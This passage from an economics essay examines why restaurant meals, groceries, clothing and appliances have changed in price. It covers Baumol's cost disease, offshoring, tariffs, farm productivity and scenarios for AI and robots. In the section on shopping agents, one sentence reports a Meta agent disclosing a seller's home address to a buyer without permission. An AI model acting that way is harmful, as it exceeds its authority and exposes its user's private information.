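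The robot must work long hours to pay for itself quickly. If it works at 60 per cent of human speed for 20 hours a day and replaces workers paid 5,126 yuan a month, the average factory wage for migrant workers in China, it would pay for itself in a little over three years. On a single eight-hour shift, it would take more than eight years. These figures exclude maintenance costs and any savings on benefits or recruitment. Aitu estimates about two years in areas with average labour costs.

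Frequent changes of style would lengthen that period. Aitu says a worker can teach the robot a new task by demonstration. But 易 reports that technicians still have to set it up and deal with faults, and that mesh fabrics, folded edges and three-dimensional seams remain difficult. Jack also sells an AI sewing machine that adjusts itself and makes new workers easier to train. 第一财经's *杰克科技：首款AI缝纫机目前月产能达2000台* (2026) reports that Jack can make 2,000 of these machines a month.

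### Low wages instead of machines

Clothing companies found long ago that moving sewing to countries with lower wages was cheaper than using robots. If a shirt needs 30 minutes of work, the labour costs $12.50 at an American rate of $25 an hour. A Chinese worker who earns 5,126 yuan for 220 hours a month costs about $3.26 an hour in wages, so the same work costs $1.63. The company saves almost $11 a shirt without reducing the sewing time.

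Whether the shirt counts as labour-intensive therefore depends on the measure. If it sells for $25 in an American shop, labour accounts for half the price at the American rate and less than 7 per cent at the Chinese rate.

Imports made up 97 per cent of the clothing supplied to the American market by 2018, according to Gordon and Ryu. Between 2000 and 2010, American output fell by 71 per cent in clothing, 38 per cent in furniture, and 33 per cent in electrical equipment and appliances.

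Offshoring may also have delayed automation. Gordon and Ryu argue that competition from imports left American manufacturers with less money for equipment and research. A study they cite, of a 1999 trade deal between the United States and China, found that offshoring made firms less willing to develop labour-saving technology for their existing products. But imports can't explain the whole slowdown in manufacturing productivity, because the slowdown was worse than clothing's in petroleum products, where imports had only a 5 per cent share.

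Moving production lowers costs once. After that, if the work gets no faster, its cost rises with wages in the new country. If Chinese pay grew by 7 per cent a year, the labour in the shirt would cost twice as much after about ten years, adding $1.63 to the cost of the shirt. The company could then move to a country with even lower wages, but there may not always be one with enough willing workers. Jack's chairman, Ruan Jixiang, told 易 that young people are leaving clothing factories in South-East Asia, South Asia and Africa too. He has an interest in saying so because he sells the robots that would replace them, but Chinese clothing companies already report that they lack 20 to 30 per cent of the workers they need.

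### Tariffs

A tariff can raise prices much faster than rising wages do. Suppose the shirt is worth $6 when it enters the United States. A 20 per cent tariff adds $1.20 to its cost, as much as a 74 per cent pay rise for the people who made it. If the shop passes on only the $1.20, the price of the $25 shirt rises by about 5 per cent. If it keeps the same percentage markup, the price rises by 20 per cent.

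That tariff would not bring the sewing back to America. A tariff would have to be about 180 per cent to offset the $10.87 gap in labour costs, ignoring shipping and differences in other costs. The tariff needed for an appliance could be much lower. If a washing machine worth $300 at the border takes two hours of work, the same wage difference comes to about $43, less than 15 per cent of its value. An American factory would also avoid the cost of shipping the machine across the Pacific.

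Tariffs also affect goods made in America from imported materials. Procter & Gamble says new or higher tariffs can change what it pays for materials, and that it may or may not pass such changes on to its customers. In the detergent example, a 20 per cent tariff on half of the ingredients would add 26 cents to the cost of a bottle, more than the 18 cents saved by halving the factory's labour.

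## What prices have done, and what the cost disease does not explain

Since the late 1990s, restaurant meals in the United States have become about a fifth more expensive relative to consumer prices overall. Groceries have not, and cleaning products, furniture and appliances have become much cheaper. The cost disease therefore fits restaurant prices fairly well, but it is a poor general account of what food and household goods cost. It also can't explain the jump in grocery prices in 2022.

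### Prices and pay since 1997

The comparison below starts in December 1997, the base month of the official indexes for appliances and cleaning products. The figures for all consumer prices, groceries and meals out run to October 2026 and come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). The furniture index runs to April, as republished in YCharts' *US Consumer Price Index* (2026). For appliances and cleaning products, the *Appliances Inflation Calculator* and the *Household Cleaning Products Inflation Calculator* give the bureau's figures for 2026 so far.

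Average hourly pay rose from $12.28 in 1997 (*Average hourly earnings of production workers on private nonfarm payrolls*) to $32.03 by February 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Average Hourly Earnings of Production and Nonsupervisory Employees, Total Private*, 2026). Both figures leave out managers and benefits. The months don't match exactly, and the bureau has since revised its old pay figures, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

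| | Change in price | Change in relative price | Working time to buy what cost $10 in 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All consumer prices | +109% | – | 49 minutes then, 39 now |
| Food away from home | +152% | +20% | 47 now |
| Food at home | +103% | −3% | 38 now |
| Cleaning products | +54% | −26% | 29 now |
| Furniture and bedding | +1% | −52% | 19 now |
| Appliances | −16% | −60% | 16 now |

Meals out behave much like the meal in Baumol's model. Their relative price has risen by about 0.6 per cent a year, while the working time needed to buy one has hardly changed in 29 years.

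Labour accounts for only part of the rise, though. On its own, the growth in restaurants' labour costs since 1987 would have made a meal only about 8 per cent more expensive relative to other goods. Other costs, such as rent and services bought from other firms, must also have risen faster than consumer prices, or profits must have grown.

The timing is also odd, because the relative price of a restaurant meal fell by about 1 per cent between the early 1980s and 1997, when the cost disease should also have been at work. Low pay may be the reason. The federal minimum wage stayed at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990 and lost about a third of its purchasing power, so restaurants could hold down their labour costs much as meatpackers did.

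The relative price of groceries has stayed almost flat since 1997, contrary to the claim that it has risen, and a shopper on average pay now works about a fifth less time for the same basket. The result is nearly the same if the comparison starts in the early 1980s, with the relative price down about 4 per cent. That is still far from the collapse in the price of computing, so groceries do fit the weaker claim that food prices have not fallen the way software prices have.

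Of the six main grocery groups, only meat, poultry, fish and eggs became more expensive relative to other goods, by 13 per cent, partly because of the recent shortage of cattle. Relative prices fell by 1 per cent for bread and cereals, 7 per cent for fruit and vegetables, 12 per cent for dairy products and 14 per cent for soft drinks, coffee and other non-alcoholic drinks.

Household goods contradict the claim. Even cleaning products became cheaper relative to other goods, although productivity in American soap factories did not grow. This was possible because factory pay is such a small part of their price. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* (2026), prices for housekeeping supplies, a wider official category that includes paper goods, rose by 67 per cent between December 1997 and the second half of 2025, also well below the rise in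 overall consumer prices. Imports were probably the main reason furniture became relatively cheaper.

The fall in appliance prices relative to consumer prices overall goes back much further. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal consumption expenditures* (2026) shows that appliance prices rose by only 37 per cent between 1929 and 2017, while consumer prices rose about 14-fold. Prices of household supplies rose sixfold over the same period, according to the Bureau, so they also fell in relative terms, but by much less.

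Part of this fall reflects better products instead of lower price tags. If a new washing machine costs 5 per cent more than the old model but statisticians judge it 10 per cent better, the price index falls by about 4.5 per cent. Someone who only wants clean clothes may not feel any richer. But quality adjustment would have to be very wrong to account for all of a 60 per cent fall in the relative price.

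Baumol's pattern is clearer in broad categories. Since December 1997, prices of services other than energy have risen by 141 per cent, while prices of goods other than food and energy have risen by only 19 per cent. Restaurant meals belong with the services and washing machines with the goods. Grocery prices have risen by an amount in between, which makes sense because producing and selling groceries combines steps with fast and slow productivity growth.

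### Farming

Productivity has grown faster in American farming than in private business as a whole, even though farming's physical, outdoor work and soft, irregular products make it look like an obvious candidate for the cost disease. Jones and Tonetti calculate that total factor productivity (TFP) in agriculture grew by 3.3 per cent a year between 1950 and 2021, compared with 1.2 per cent in private business. At those rates, a given amount of land, machinery and labour produced about ten times as much value on farms by the end of the period, but only 2.3 times as much in the average business.

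The US Department of Agriculture's own estimate is much lower, at about 1.5 per cent a year since 1948. Most of the difference comes from how the two measures treat what farmers buy, such as feed, seed, fertiliser and fuel. The department compares a farm's whole output with all its inputs, including these. Jones and Tonetti use value added, which is output minus bought inputs, and compare it with labour and capital alone. The two are related like this:

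TFP growth in value added ≈ TFP growth in total output / value added as a share of output

Suppose a farm sells $100 of crops and spends $55 on seed, fertiliser and fuel, which leaves $45 of value added. If it then grows 1.5 per cent more with the same inputs, its sales rise by 1.5 per cent to $101.50, and its value added rises by 3.3 per cent to $46.50. A value-added share of 45 per cent is plausible for American farms, so the two estimates are probably consistent.

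The 3.3 per cent is the right figure to compare with the 1.2 per cent for private business, because both use value added. Comparing the department's 1.5 per cent with 1.2 would make farming look almost ordinary. The department's figure is better for estimating how much cheaper a bushel of corn could become, because the price of corn also has to cover the cost of fertiliser.

According to the department's figures, farm output nearly tripled between 1948 and 2021, while total inputs hardly increased. Farmers used about three quarters less labour and more than a quarter less land, but more chemicals and other bought inputs. Output per hour of farm work therefore rose about 11-fold.

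Machines replaced most farm labour. Jones and Tonetti mention that one combine harvester does the threshing that once took dozens of workers, and that farmers who used to till with an ox and plough now use satellite-guided tractors. Weedkillers replaced much of the hoeing.

Breeding and fertiliser made each plant and animal produce more, which machines could not do. An acre of American corn yielded about 38 bushels in 1950 and about 177 in 2021. A dairy cow gave about 5,300 pounds of milk a year in 1950 and now gives about 24,000.

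In *Growth, Efficiency, and Yield of Commercial Broilers from 1957, 1978, and 2005*, Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) separated the effect of breeding from that of better feed by raising old and new breeds of chicken on the same modern feed. At eight weeks, the 1957 breed weighed 0.9 kilograms, the 1978 breed 1.8 and the 2005 breed 4.2. A farmer who looks after a shed of birds for eight weeks gets more than four times as much chicken from the 2005 breed as from the 1957 breed, without working any faster.

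Software contributed little to most of farming's gains, because they began decades before farmers had cheap computers. According to Jones and Tonetti, TFP in the publishing industry, which includes software companies, grew more slowly than in farming, at 1.8 per cent a year between 1987 and 2017. The publishing figure also covers newspapers, so it is not a fair measure of software alone. Even so, the comparison shows that an industry can improve quickly while handling heavy, dirty, living things.

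Farmers could also change the product to suit the machine, which restaurants mostly can't do. In the 1960s, Californian researchers bred a tomato that ripened all at once and was tough enough for a mechanical harvester, and growers of canning tomatoes soon stopped picking by hand. Nobody has managed this for strawberries, which people still pick one by one.

Productivity gains in farming have lowered the relative prices of farm products. Corn sold for about $1.50 a bushel in 1950 and about $4 in 2025, while consumer prices rose more than 13-fold, so corn's relative price fell by about 80 per cent. Shoppers now notice little of this because farm value added is only 6.7 cents of the food dollar. If farm value added keeps getting cheaper by 2.1 per cent a year relative to the average product, it will lower the relative price of food by only about 0.14 per cent a year. Productivity gains have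 reduced farming to a small part of the grocery bill, as Baumol's reasoning about mixed products would predict.

### Tests across many industries

Testing whether slow productivity growth generally raises relative prices requires evidence from more than a handful of products. In *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), the Yale economist William Nordhaus used accounts for about 60 American industries between 1948 and 2001 to compare each industry's productivity growth with the growth of its prices, output, employment and pay.

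Prices behaved almost exactly as Baumol had predicted. When an industry's productivity grew one percentage point a year faster than another's, its prices grew nearly one point a year slower. Almost all the benefit of faster productivity growth therefore went to customers rather than to the industry's workers and owners. Industries with slow productivity growth also tended to lose real output relative to other industries, as buyers changed what they bought. These industries' share of spending still grew, which held back productivity growth in the whole economy.

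The result for prices is partly built into the data, because statisticians calculate most industries' output by adjusting sales for price changes. If a price index shows a 3 per cent rise when prices actually rose 1 per cent, measured productivity growth will be about 2 percentage points too low, and the industry will appear to have the cost disease. Nordhaus also looked separately at industries with better output data and found the same pattern, so measurement error is unlikely to explain all of it.

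Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok, who made the calculation about Beethoven's quartet, reached a similar conclusion in *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* (2019). They concentrated on American education and health care, and examined rival explanations first. They found, for example, that administration had grown too little to explain the rise in the cost of schooling. Most of the money went on teachers, doctors and other skilled workers, whose pay had to keep up with what they could earn elsewhere.

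Their conclusion supports the general mechanism but only partly applies to food. Schools and hospitals depend on graduates, whose pay grew quickly, while restaurants and meat plants mostly employ people without degrees. Their method also relies on ruling out other causes, and they may have missed some.

Later work has mostly confirmed the effect on prices and questioned the effect on growth. Jochen Hartwig repeated Nordhaus's tests with European data in *Testing the Baumol–Nordhaus Model with EU KLEMS Data* (2011) and again found that relative prices rose where productivity grew slowly. In *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Baumol's Disease* (2024), Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi expect the disease to slow American growth less in future than it has in the past, because people can switch from services with slow productivity growth to services with faster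 growth, for example by ordering a takeaway instead of eating in a restaurant.

### Whether wages move together

Baumol's model depends on pay rising at similar rates in different industries, regardless of their productivity growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks 30 service industries, most of them since 1987. Their productivity growth ranges from −2.3 to 10.7 per cent a year, while growth in hourly pay and benefits ranges only from 2.0 to 5.5 per cent.

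Workers' pay does not depend on their own industry's productivity. At the two extremes, output per hour since 1987 has risen about 48-fold at wireless phone companies and fallen by more than half at couriers. Yet hourly pay has roughly tripled for couriers and only doubled at the phone companies.

In a straight-line fit across 23 of these industries, each extra percentage point of yearly productivity growth goes with only about 0.06 points of extra pay growth. Leaving out the wireless companies, an unusual case, raises this to 0.19 points. Either way, more than four fifths of any difference in productivity growth shows up in the growth of unit labour cost, as the cost disease requires.

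Pay in large sectors shows the same pattern over a shorter period. Between 1995 and 2000, hourly earnings rose by 16 per cent in manufacturing and by 23 per cent in retail trade, which then included restaurants. Productivity grew much faster in manufacturing, so pay there should have risen faster if each industry shared its gains only with its own workers.

Pay rose "together" only loosely. Growth of 2.0 per cent a year doubles pay over 38 years, while 5.5 per cent multiplies it by more than seven. Some of that gap reflects changes in who works in an industry, because the bureau doesn't adjust these figures for skill or experience. If a travel company replaces booking clerks with programmers, its average pay rises even if nobody gets a raise.

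Pay in different industries moves together even less from one year to the next. In 2025 it rose by 13.8 per cent at newspaper publishers and fell by 1.3 per cent at wired telephone companies. Meatpackers' ten years of falling real wages show that pay in one industry can diverge from the rest for a long time. The assumption that pay moves together works well over several decades but badly over a few years, so the cost disease is better at explaining long-run price changes than short-run ones.

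### The jump in grocery prices in 2022

American grocery prices rose by 11.4 per cent in 2022. The cost disease can't have caused this rise, because productivity and relative wages change too slowly.

If productivity stood still throughout the grocery supply chain while growing by 2 per cent a year in the rest of the economy, the relative price of groceries would rise by a little over 0.9 per cent a year, because pay and benefits account for 47.1 cents of each dollar spent on them. An 11.4 per cent increase would take more than 11 years at that rate. Labour costs throughout the chain would have had to rise by 24 per cent to cause that increase on their own in a single year.

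Most of the 11.4 per cent rise in grocery prices was general inflation. Consumer prices rose by 8.0 per cent in 2022, so groceries became only about 3 per cent more expensive relative to other things. That is still more than the cost disease would produce in three years, even in the extreme case, and the long-run trend in relative grocery prices is slightly downward.

The Associated Press's *The 'rockets and feathers' effect* (2026) describes several causes of the price surge and its aftermath, none of which involves workers whose productivity has fallen behind. The war in Ukraine raised prices, and bird flu later pushed egg prices to a record. Coffee costs 54 per cent more than in 2019, after drought in Vietnam, heavy rain in Indonesia and hot, dry weather in Brazil. Fresh tomato prices rose by 19.5 per cent in the year to June 2026, mainly because of a new tariff on Mexican tomatoes.

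Sharp movements like these are normal for crops. The price of lettuce in American shops rose by 33 per cent between December 1997 and January 1998, though productivity in lettuce picking can hardly have changed in a month.

You would expect prices to rise steadily where wages are the largest cost, and restaurant prices did so in 2026. They rose every month from April to October, by between 0.2 and 0.5 per cent. Grocery prices were less steady. They rose by 0.7 per cent in April, barely changed from May to September and rose by 0.4 per cent in October. Energy prices fell by 5.7 per cent in June and rose by 5.2 per cent in September.

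Expensive fuel raises the cost of some foods much more than others. Petrol cost 37 per cent more in October 2026 than a year earlier. If diesel rose by the same percentage from $4 a gallon, the 1,000-mile trip in the pasta example would cost $230 more for a truck that travels 6.5 miles per gallon. That is only 0.6 cents for each of the 40,000 packets. Fuel matters more for food that needs a heated greenhouse, a refrigerated truck or a lot of fertiliser, which manufacturers make from natural gas.

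Grocery prices rose sharply in 2022 and have since fallen slowly, if at all. In July 2026 the Department of Agriculture forecast that they would rise by another 2.7 per cent over the year, close to the historical average of 2.6 per cent. So inflation has returned to normal, but grocery prices still include the 2022 increase.

The economist Jared Bernstein, a former adviser to President Biden, gave the Associated Press three reasons why prices are slow to fall. Shops don't want to cut the price of stock they bought when wholesale prices were high. Food companies are reluctant to give up the extra revenue from higher prices. Shoppers also compare prices less when prices are falling than when they are rising, so shops have less reason to cut them further.

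Over ten years, the cost disease should keep raising a product's relative price, whereas a shock should raise it once and then leave it level or drifting back. The two are easy to confuse while the price is still high. Appliance prices, for example, rose by 19 per cent between 2017 and 2022 and have since fallen by 5 per cent. Walmart cut prices on ground beef, ice cream and several other products in July 2026, so some food prices may be starting to fall too.

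### Profits

Grocers keep very little of what customers pay, though many people blame them for high food prices. Chicago Booth Review's *Cheap Groceries Could Come at a High Price* (2026) reports that operating profits in the previous year were 1 per cent of sales at Kroger and Albertsons, and 4 per cent at Walmart. If these companies gave up all their profit, a $100 basket would cost $99 at Kroger and $96 at Walmart.

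New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has promised 30 per cent off basic foods at five shops that the city will own. In a University of Chicago poll of economists, more than 85 per cent, weighted by confidence, agreed that taxpayers, rather than forgone profits, would have to pay for the vast majority of that discount. At Kroger's profit margin, forgone profits would cover only $1 of a $30 discount. Cheaper rent might help, but several panellists expected a city to run the shops less efficiently than a private chain would.

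Margins also can't explain a long rise in prices unless they keep widening. A shop that always keeps 4 per cent of sales charges more than one that keeps 1 per cent, but its prices rise no faster. Margins did widen after the pandemic. The US Federal Trade Commission found in *Feeding America in a Time of Crisis* (2024) that food retailers' revenue exceeded their costs by 7 per cent in the first nine months of 2023, up from the previous peak of 5.6 per cent in 2015. That change would raise prices by about 1.3 per cent, a small part of the increase after 2020.

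Market power probably matters more among manufacturers. PepsiCo raised its prices by double-digit percentages in every quarter of 2022 and 2023, citing ingredient and packaging costs, and later cut the price of some snacks when customers bought less. A company with many close competitors could hardly have kept raising prices that much for two years.

In the detergent example, the $12 bottle would cost about $1.77 less if the manufacturer had the same costs but earned only the profit margin of McBride, the own-brand maker. That is nearly ten times the saving from halving factory labour. A consultant quoted by the Associated Press put the saving from switching to a shop's own brand at 40 per cent, though part of that comes from spending less on advertising.

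### Rent and regulation

Rent can raise the price of a meal even if restaurant workers' productivity and pay keep up with everyone else's. Rents on American homes have risen by 28 per cent relative to consumer prices since December 1997. If restaurants' rents rose as much, and rent started at 8 per cent of the price of a meal, this would have made meals about 2 per cent more expensive. This has little to do with the cost disease, because the limits on space on a busy street are mostly land and planning rules. Restaurants in cities with expensive housing also have to pay their staff enough to live nearby, but this effect is harder to measure.

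Some regulations raise food prices directly. The United States limits sugar imports to protect its growers, and the Government Accountability Office estimated in *Sugar Program* (2023) that this costs consumers between $2.5 billion and $3.5 billion a year. That is less than 0.4 per cent of what Americans spend on groceries.

Minimum wages can have a larger effect on particular meals. In April 2024, California raised the minimum for workers at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour, a 25 per cent increase. If every restaurant worker earned the minimum, and their pay made up 44.2 cents of each dollar spent on meals, prices would have to rise by about 11 per cent to cover the increase. The real effect must be smaller, because many workers already earned more than $16 and restaurants can cut hours or accept lower profits. A law like this can also bring forward wage rises that the cost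 disease would have caused anyway, so it is hard to separate the two effects in a single year's menu prices.

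## How more capable AI and robots could change these prices

More capable AI could make a restaurant meal more expensive or cheaper, depending mostly on how it affects the pay of people who cook, carry and clean. If people keep doing these jobs while the rest of the economy gets richer, the cost disease gets worse. It weakens or reverses if office workers lose their jobs and compete for kitchen work, or if cheap robots take over the work. AI may also change profit margins, and data centres compete with restaurants and factories for electricity and building workers.

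### Pay for physical work

If restaurant pay rises, Baumol's mechanism would be working at a faster pace, and people made richer by AI would also eat out more often. If accountants instead lose their jobs to AI and some of them apply to restaurants, managers can fill every shift without raising pay.

The table shows how a $20 meal changes over ten years in both cases. Pay makes up $11.82 of the starting price, based on labour's share of 59.1 cents in each dollar Americans spend on food away from home. Productivity grows by 0.6 per cent a year, as it has in restaurants since 1987, and other costs rise at the same rate as consumer prices. All amounts exclude inflation. The last column is for a cook who starts on $20 an hour.

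| Yearly change in pay for this work | Labour in the meal | Price of the meal | Time the cook works to buy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $11.82 | $20.00 | 60 minutes |
| Up 3% | $14.96 | $23.14 | 52 minutes |
| No change | $11.13 | $19.31 | 58 minutes |
| Down 2% | $9.10 | $17.28 | 63 minutes |

In this example, the meal becomes more expensive relative to other goods only if pay grows by more than 0.6 per cent a year after inflation. Average hourly pay in the United States has grown by about 0.8 per cent a year since 1997, so even a small slowdown in pay growth could stop labour from pushing up the relative price of meals.

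When pay falls by 2 per cent a year, the meal gets 14 per cent cheaper, but the cook has to work longer to buy one. People whose income does not come from physical work, such as shareholders, gain from the lower price. When pay rises by 3 per cent a year, the meal gets 16 per cent more expensive, but the cook can afford more meals.

Relatively few displaced office workers might be enough to cause such a fall. American food services employ about 12.5 million people. If another three million joined them and the total wage bill stayed the same, average pay would drop by 19 per cent, about as much as after ten annual cuts of 2 per cent. The fall would probably be smaller, because cheaper meals would attract more customers. Minimum wages would also stop pay from falling in some places, leaving some applicants unemployed.

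Which case is more likely may depend on how quickly the world can build machines. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, model an economy with an ordinary market sector and a public sector that relies more on labour. In both sectors, the cost of a unit of output is:

unit cost = (cost of machine work)^I × (wage)^(1 − I)

When machines take over a larger share of tasks, wages rise if firms can get as many machines as they want at an unchanged price, and labour-intensive services become relatively more expensive. If the stock of machines is fixed, wages fall in the main scenario, because machines become expensive and workers crowd into the remaining tasks.

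AI could bring fast growth without raising restaurant prices much, because wages rise little even in the favourable version. In the main scenario, machines take over another 5 per cent of all market-sector tasks, each newly automated task costs 20 per cent less at first, and output grows by 12 per cent. If machines did 40 per cent of the tasks to begin with, the formula implies that wages rise by only about 2 per cent, since most of the extra income goes to the owners of machines. A restaurant that automated nothing would then have to charge about 1.2 per cent more relative to other goods, or 24 cents on a $20 meal.

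Office layoffs could raise meal prices in the short run. Employers rarely cut nominal pay, and laid-off analysts don't immediately become line cooks. *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026), a Bank of Canada working paper, models one sector that adopts AI and another that doesn't. The central bank can reduce unemployment in the first sector by cutting interest rates, but this also increases spending in the second, where there are no idle workers, so prices there rise. In the paper's example, full employment requires a rate cut of 3.34 percentage points if AI replaces workers, and 1.48 points if it makes them more productive.

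Neither case is clearly visible yet. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that AI's effects on jobs and productivity have been small so far, apart from some effect on people early in their careers and on a few narrow occupations.

Customers' taste for human service could keep pay up for some of the work. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* argues that when machines can make most things cheaply, something else becomes scarce, and it mentions a coffee chain that is hiring more baristas per shop and rolling back automation. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, by contrast, expects labour's share of all income to end up near zero. It adds that the share could stay higher solely because of a few star entertainers, in which case waiters would not benefit.

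### Robots, energy and land

A cheap general-purpose robot would let productivity in cooking and cleaning grow quickly instead of slowly. A robot that cost $40,000, lasted three years and worked 4,000 hours a year as fast as a person would cost about $4 an hour, including upkeep and electricity, compared with $25 for a worker. As of late 2026, no robot comes close to this in a kitchen.

If such robots did 80 per cent of the work throughout the supply chain and competition passed on all the savings, the $20 meal would cost $12.06. Of that, $2.36 would go on people's pay and $1.51 on robots. The other $8.18, which includes taxes, imported inputs, profits and the return on land and buildings, would make up two thirds of the price. Halving the cost of the robots again would take off only another 76 cents. The price of groceries, which take less labour, would fall by about 32 per cent.

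Some of the $8.18 would fall too. Robots could build and repair kitchens, and cheaper labour abroad would lower the price of imports, but land may not get cheaper. Marginal Revolution's *A household expenditure approach to measuring AI progress* (2025) argues that AI is unlikely to lower rents, because the main constraint is supply, and suggests that it might even raise them by making it more profitable for talented people to live near each other. It adds that AI might make it easier to live somewhere remote, such as Maine, which would save people money even if rents didn't fall.

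According to the same post, food is likely to get cheaper only in the longer run, as AI helps to develop stronger crops and better irrigation. Even that would do little to lower the price of a restaurant meal, because farms receive so little of that price.

Energy is unlikely to limit the use of robots in restaurants. A robot that draws one kilowatt uses 15 cents of electricity an hour at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, a small part of the robot's $4 hourly cost. Robots would need to work about 13 billion hours a year to do 80 per cent of American restaurant work. That would use about 13 terawatt-hours, or 0.3 per cent of the country's electricity. Energy would matter more if robots made the whole economy many times larger.

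### Shopping agents and personalised prices

AI could also lower prices by making it easier to find a better deal, even if production methods stay the same. *AI may prove disinflationary because agents can negotiate contracts and deals* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Jeremy Siegel, an emeritus finance professor at the Wharton School, thinks AI agents could attack "inertial monopolies", companies that keep customers on poor terms because switching is a nuisance. More than 25 years ago, he expected the internet to do something similar, but he says the results were mixed because people still had to do the switching themselves.

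Meta's agent Muse can already pay for things and could buy the groceries for a recipe its user has saved. It also makes mistakes. In Toronto, a Muse agent sold an item on Facebook Marketplace and gave the buyer the seller's home address without permission.

Siegel's examples are banks, phone companies and insurers. Grocers have much less profit to give up, since Kroger's operating profit is about 1 per cent of sales. Buying from several shops to get bargains also creates more physical work. If an agent saves 5 per cent by splitting a $150 order between two shops, the $7.50 saving is less than the $11.67 estimated earlier for a delivery.

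Agents could save more by choosing different products from the same shop. If a fifth of the $150 basket is branded products with own-brand equivalents costing 40 per cent less, switching saves $12 without an extra delivery. Shoppers can do this now, but many don't bother or prefer the brand. If agents did it for millions of households, companies such as Procter & Gamble would come under more pressure than supermarkets.

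Retailers also want to use AI to set a different price for each shopper, according to a consumer protection expert in CBS News' *Why AI could end the price tag as we know it*. Bharwani, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI for American Households*, count this "surveillance-based pricing" among the ways AI already costs families money. They wrote the report for the Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group that wants stronger regulation.

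Personalised pricing raises profits more reliably than it raises the average price. Suppose a bottle of detergent costs a shop $9, and three customers would pay up to $14, $12 and $10 for it. With a single price, the shop earns most by charging $12, which brings in two customers and a profit of $6. If it knows what each customer would pay, it can charge $14, $12 and $10 and make a profit of $9. One customer pays $2 more and another now buys the detergent, but the average price is still $12, so a price index might not change.

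The shop could charge $14 only if that customer didn't look elsewhere. An agent that always checks a rival selling the same bottle for $10 would prevent this. But an agent also has a lot of information about its user's budget and habits that would be valuable to a shop. Whether agents lower prices may therefore depend on who pays for them and what they reveal to shops.

### What data centres use up

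So far, the AI boom has raised some prices. Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centres has pushed up the price of inputs such as memory chips by enough to raise headline inflation. Software prices have risen too, perhaps partly because programs now include AI features. CBS News' *AI is driving up consumer prices* reports that the boom has made smartphones and other gadgets more expensive. Bharwani and colleagues say it has also raised household energy bills.

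These increases add little to the price of a meal. If energy makes up 4 per cent of a restaurant's costs and its price rises by a quarter, the $20 meal costs 20 cents more. Building costs matter less. A restaurant that costs $1.5 million to build, lasts ten years and sells $2.5 million of food a year spends 6 per cent of its sales on the building, so a 10 per cent rise in construction costs adds 12 cents. Both estimates rest on assumptions, but these would have to be badly wrong for data centres to affect the price of the meal as much as wages do.

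Economists disagree about how many construction workers it takes to build data centres. Krugman (2026), in *One More Reason Americans Hate AI*, argues that the boom has raised interest rates and created hardly any jobs, and notes that construction is only about a third of a data centre's cost. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, replies that spending is the wrong measure. Construction employment has grown since late 2022, with the largest gains in the trades that data centres need, and construction workers' real wages have risen since mid-2022. Smith's evidence is more relevant to jobs, though other building projects may also have contributed. If he is right, the boom benefits electricians but slightly hurts anyone fitting out a restaurant or a meat plant.

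Higher interest rates could also delay automation. Ignoring interest, the hypothetical $150,000 machine discussed earlier breaks even at 75 per cent use. With 5 per cent interest on an average debt of $75,000, it needs 81 per cent use to break even, and with 8 per cent interest it needs 85 per cent. If the race to build AI raises interest rates, it may therefore make AI-controlled robots harder for a small food company to afford.

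### "Moore's Law for Everything"

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known forecast of falling prices in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). He imagined housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years for decades. nishio's reader's notes on the essay, also titled *Moore's Law for Everything*, explain that goods and services get cheaper because the price of many kinds of labour that go into them approaches zero once powerful AI is part of the workforce.

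Free labour alone would not produce such a fall. With no labour costs anywhere in the supply chain, the $20 meal would still cost $8.18. At Altman's pace, the price would reach that level in about two and a half years. For it to keep halving after that, taxes, rents and profits would have to shrink too. Altman seems to have understood part of this problem. His example was a house that robots build on land the owner already has, and in his 2025 essay *Three Observations* he wrote that many goods would eventually become much cheaper but that land might become much more expensive.

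In *We're Missing a Key Reason Why Americans Hate AI*, published on 2 October, the journalist Derek Thompson contrasts promises like these with what has happened since. According to Neely's summary in *AI was sold as a deflation machine* (2026), people heard that AI would take their jobs and make everything cheap. Instead, nearly everyone still has a job and prices are rising, partly because of spending on AI, while an American measure of consumer confidence is at its lowest since 2014. Neely's explanation is that the downsides of a new technology arrive early and locally, as a higher bill or a nearby building site, while the benefits arrive later and are spread thinly.

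Thompson is right about prices so far, but those prices don't yet refute Altman's mechanism. Clark (2023), in *Moore's law for Everything*, quotes the timetable in Altman's 2021 essay, which predicted that computers would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, and start doing assembly-line work within a decade. The first prediction came true well before its deadline. The second has until 2031, and physical work matters most for a meal or a shirt. Altman's record on software is therefore a poor guide to whether he will be right about food.

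### How long the weak links last

Altman's critics in economics mostly accept that AI will become very capable, but they doubt that this is enough. Aghion and colleagues argue that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

Aghion and colleagues combine automation with the cost disease in one model. Each year, machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do, so the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero. Labour still earns about two thirds of all income in the long run in their main example, because the automated goods become so cheap that people spend little on them. The result depends on the pace of automation, which they assume because economists don't know enough to predict it.

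To estimate that pace, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list essential tasks in each industry that a person could in principle perform, then classify each task as done fully, partly or not at all by machines. They averaged the answers. They estimated that machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks in private business each year. The rate was 1.6 per cent in retailing and 4.2 per cent in computer manufacturing. Automating half of the tasks people still do would take about 43 years at the retail rate and 16 or 17 years at the computer manufacturing rate.

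They build two scenarios on these figures:

- AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Economic growth speeds up, but reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075.
- AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry. Growth accelerates until income becomes infinite, on paper, around 2060.

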